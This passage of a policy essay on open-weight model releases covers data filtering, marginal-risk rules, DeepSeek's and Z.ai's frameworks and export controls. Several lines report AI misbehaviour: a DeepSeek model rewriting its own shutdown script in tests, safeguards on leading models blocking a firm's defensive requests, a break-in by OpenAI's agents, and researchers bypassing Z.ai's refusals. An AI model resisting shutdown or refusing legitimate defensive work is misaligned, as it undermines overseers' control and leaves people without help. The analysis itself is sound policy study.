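A comparison with Kimi K3 suggests that the security practice mattered. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 and K3 scored about the same on DeepSWE, a test of software work (66.9 and 67.5), and on a command-line test (88.2 and 88.3), but GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher at writing exploits. K3 scored 21 points higher than the older GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE but only 8 points higher on exploits. So a model can apparently get much better at programming without improving as much at writing exploits.

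The comparison is rough, because the models differ in size and developer, and Moonshot may have trained K3 on security tasks too. A cleaner experiment would repeat GLM-5.3's post-training without the vulnerability tasks. If exploit scores still doubled, coding practice would be responsible, and leaving out the security tasks would not prevent the increase.

Even if those tasks turned out to be responsible, the protection might not last, because K3's weights are public and anyone with the money can add the missing training. A filtered biology model is different because an attacker has to supply knowledge from outside, whereas a strong coding model already has most of what it needs.

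### What honest users lose

Filtering lowers scores on general tests only slightly, but those tests include few of the questions that people who need the missing subject would ask. Rathi and Radford tested their filtered models on common health questions. After word-by-word filtering, the answers were at least ten times less likely to be correct, while whole-document filtering reduced accuracy less. One answer included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and a fluent error like this may be worse than no answer for someone with a real symptom.

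Refusal training can help, and it works better after word-by-word filtering. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model trained on data filtered this way learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. With whole-document filtering, a model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Word-by-word filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, which the researchers had meant to preserve. A filter for hazardous virology would probably cause similar losses for people who work on vaccines.

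A legitimate laboratory could restore the knowledge itself with a few hours of computing, since it already has the text that was filtered out. Filtering is therefore less of a burden on specialists, but for the same reason it can't stop a specialist with bad intentions. Other legitimate users could apply for access to a closed model that has the full knowledge.

Removing cyber skill would have greater drawbacks, because defenders use it every day. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A model that couldn't recognise a vulnerability would also be worse at programming and might write vulnerable code.

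### Which attackers the safeguards stop

The answer depends on what the attacker has besides the model. The table assumes a model of about 7 billion parameters for biology. For exploit writing, it uses the earlier rough estimate that adding that skill to a large model might cost $770,000.

| Attacker | Biology filtered before pretraining | Biology unlearned afterwards | Security practice left out of training |
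|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model as released | Good protection, unless the user can supply the missing information | Partial protection | The attacker still gets whatever exploit skill comes with coding |
| Can retrain a model and has $100, but no suitable text | Fairly good protection | Little or none | Some protection, because practice costs far more |
| Can retrain a model and has $100 and suitable text | Probably none | None | Some protection, for the same reason |
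| A professional team with close to $1 million | Little, unless it can't get the text | None | Probably little |

Filtering therefore works best as a safeguard against a beginner in biology who has neither hazardous text nor the expertise to judge it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes the same person, so filtering is well worth the loss of a few per cent of the training text. Nobody has tested it on models as large as today's leading open ones, where web search and stronger reasoning might make up for more of the missing knowledge.

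Tse and colleagues point out that beginners can use models modified by more skilled teams. Filtering therefore protects against beginners only until one of those teams publishes a copy with the dangerous skills restored.

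## Release rules that compare a model with what is already public

No safeguard inside a model's weights stops every attacker, so a developer still has to decide whether to publish each model. The developer can decide by asking how much danger the release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk and defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

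Suppose attackers would cause 20 serious incidents a year without a new model and 21 with it. The marginal risk is one incident a year, even if attackers use the new model in ten of the 21, because they would have caused nine of those ten without it. Marginal risk is the natural measure for a single release, because withholding the model can't remove older ones from attackers' computers and would prevent only the one extra incident.

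The full method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For attacks on browsers, an evaluator would:

1. specify the threat, such as criminals who build exploits from published fixes;
2. estimate how often this happens without open models;
3. examine existing defences, such as automatic updates;
4. measure what the new model adds;
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
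6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. They considered this risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders had coped with earlier tools of this kind. They were writing in February 2024, when open models were much weaker, and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

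### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. It concluded that the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

The choice of comparison skewed the result in both directions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks but tested rival open models as released, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. For closed models, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading the safeguards. Few attackers could get that much out of o3, so this comparison understated what gpt-oss added.

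A test that is too easy can also hide marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how, and that the best models were within five points of human experts. When all the leading models score about as well as experts, their scores will be close even if one model is much more useful in a laboratory.

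OpenAI's gpt-oss also stayed below a fixed limit, the High level of the company's framework, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that exceeded the limit but added little to the existing danger.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the same rule and publishes a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the best public one.

| Release | Best public model before | New model | Increase allowed by the rule | Total increase |
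|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 155 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 155 | 160 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 160 | 165 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 165 | 170 | 5 | 20 |

All four releases pass, but together they raise the public level by 20 points, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If the hazard threshold is 168, the fourth release crosses it even though it raises the level no more than each of the others did. The four models could come from four firms, each following the rule. Lowering the allowance to 1 point would only spread the same rise over 20 releases.

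The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls making open releases depend on that comparison a "slippery slope".

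A fixed baseline would stop the drift. If developers always compared new models with the public level of 150, only the first release in the table would pass. OpenAI's High level for biology uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives with that from tools available in 2021.

Drift isn't always dangerous, because defences can improve too. If they raised the hazard threshold by 5 points between releases, the fourth model would be no closer to it than the first. But someone would have to check that this had happened, and a rule that only compares a model with other models doesn't require that check.

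### Whether refusing achieves anything

A developer can reply that withholding a model is pointless because another firm will soon publish an equally good one. This is a good argument if an equal model is already public, since withholding another then protects almost nobody, unless the new model is much cheaper to run or easier to retrain.

The argument that a capability is already public is weak when a firm is the first to release it. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 at writing exploits. CAISI still ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model in September 2026, after its release. Withholding it would have kept that level of capability from the public for at least some weeks. A rule that allowed only small increases over public models would have barred this release, so comparison with public models gives some protection against sudden jumps.

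The value of refusing to release a model depends on when another firm would release an equal one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival does so in four months, and a 30% chance that nobody does for a year. Refusing then delays public access by an average of 6.4 months (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12). That is as long as most recent estimates of the entire lag between open and closed models in cyber skills, and a developer that assumed a rival was about to release would overlook it.

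Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Two firms might both prefer that nobody publish a model of this strength, yet both publish one because each expects the other to. The first release speeds up the next, since competitors can train the published model further or train their own models on its outputs. If a firm says others would have caught up anyway, its own release may have helped them do so sooner.

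### Fixed thresholds and rivals that ignore them

A fixed threshold doesn't change when somebody publishes a better model. A firm that refuses to publish anything above 160 before the first release in the table will still refuse after the fourth. But the threshold binds only firms that adopt it, and a single developer that ignores it can raise the public level to 170. The cautious firm then loses users, and its restraint protects fewer people than before.

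OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

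The last condition prevents OpenAI from just matching a careless rival, but it could still permit a large drop in safeguards. A competitor that publishes weights can't monitor the copies people download or ban the accounts of people who misuse them, so even modest safeguards on a closed model would be more protective. The overall-risk condition matters more, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The clause therefore lets some of the drift back into a framework built on fixed thresholds.

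### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that combines the two kinds of rule. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but said for the first time when it would withhold them. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so the policy may not be final.

DeepSeek gives each model a separate level for cyberattack, chemistry and biology, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model with a mediocre overall score can still face the strictest conditions in one domain. The conditions below come from 程's (2026) account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

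| Level | The model's ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model but below the closed frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without outside filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
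| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines |

The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, and DeepSeek bases them on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The red lines are fixed, while the policy's levels depend on other firms' models.

If every developer published only L1 models, the best open model would never improve. But if someone other than DeepSeek publishes a model that is past a red line, any weaker DeepSeek model counts as L1 and avoids the red-line analysis, even if it is also past the line. For example, GLM-5.3 can write working browser exploits, so a new model that was slightly worse at writing them would count as L1. DeepSeek says it won't proceed with any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but an L1 model would get less scrutiny.

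A model's level can also fall while its weights stay the same. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 160 in some domain, when the best closed model scores 158 and the best open one 150. DeepSeek's model is L3. Six months later the best closed model scores 165, so DeepSeek's model drops to L2. If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 161, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. The wait may have given defenders time to prepare, but the level falls whether or not they used it.

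The choice of test can also change a model's level. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 on CyberGym but trailed it by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. Under DeepSeek's policy, the first result would have put GLM-5.3 at L3 and the second at L2. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, which would let it choose the more convenient result.

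DeepSeek's most useful requirement is probably testing without outside filters, since those filters don't come with the weights. In recent tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek's policy also requires evaluators to record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. If they measure the cumulative contribution from a fixed date, drift should be visible.

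DeepSeek makes all these judgements itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, safety, law and product. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to state its reasons for each release in the model's documentation, but it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the margin is wide or narrow.

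### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai had already delayed an open release for safety reasons. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

According to eWeek, Z.ai added protections meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing, and restricted the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted partners. That report dates from the start of the two weeks, so it is evidence of Z.ai's plans but not of its test results.

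The two-week delay gave the partners a short head start and was long enough to train the model to refuse more often, but it was far too short for most maintainers to repair their software. The added refusals seem to have achieved little, since Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple techniques and no hosting company blocked the Firefox experiment. The restrictions on exploit functions could apply only to Z.ai's own service, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release.

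*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write that November, is more demanding. Tse and colleagues say warning levels should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a closed developer's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. They also consider who might attack, where people will use the model and how well society could cope. A stronger power grid could therefore justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently chose instead to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

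### What governments can do after publication

A government can cut off access to a closed model almost immediately. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. No company can switch off a model for all its users once the weights are public.

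Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are one possible chokepoint, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and many beginners would have to use a host. Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialist hosting firms know which models they run, so they could help monitor for misuse.

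Rules for hosts would affect the least capable attackers most, because a well-funded group could rent ordinary servers and run the model itself. Hosts in other countries might also ignore the rules. Monitoring would reduce the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to choose open models.

The US government has considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with listed foreign companies. Axios says this would effectively bar Americans from using the developers' models without a licence. Listing them could discourage American businesses from building on those models and make it harder for the developers to fund new ones. It would not remove existing copies, and criminals would probably ignore the licence requirement.

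In July the administration threatened sanctions for covert distillation while defending open weights in general. That policy targets how a developer made a model regardless of what the model can do, so a developer could face sanctions for covertly distilling a harmless model from Claude but not for independently building a dangerous one.

Governments have more power over a model before it is published. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download models made for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to identify themselves to use stronger ones. Vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, but the public could not download them. Regulators would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier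 that any of these indicated.

This rule would set a fixed threshold and have an outsider judge whether a model crosses it, which would remove two weaknesses of the developers' own policies. Regulators would have to consider more than the amount of computing used in training, which the European Union uses as a sign of risk. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ greatly in their skill at exploits, but they share a pretrained base, so a limit based on pretraining would apply equally to both.

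The proposal would still need nearly every country with a capable developer to take part. Toh and Jain suggest an international body to set access standards, the way the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But that organisation can't make anyone follow its standards, and companies adopt them because their products have to work together. A developer gains no such advantage from keeping its weights private.

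### The case against restricting open models

Restrictions would also take useful models away from honest people. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open models such as private use on local machines, adaptation to languages that large firms neglect, and independent checks of developers' claims. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. They also note that open weights aren't enough for some research, which needs the training data too.

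Keeping a model closed can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. A rule that kept GLM-5.2 closed might have left Hugging Face without a capable model.

The US government's 2024 review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for changes. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, and it may still be for biology, where the evidence on how much models help beginners is inconclusive. It is out of date for cyberattacks, because GLM-5.3 has produced exploits for Firefox.

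The small marginal risk of releasing a new model should be compared with its marginal benefit, though supporters of open release often compare it with the total benefit of open models. If a release adds little danger because an almost equal model is already public, it also adds little for most honest users, who can download the existing model too. Delaying one model by six months wouldn't deprive hospitals of private AI or end independent research. The delay would do more harm if the new model could do something the old ones can't, such as run on a cheap laptop or handle a neglected language, but a developer could often release that improvement without making the model better at writing exploits.
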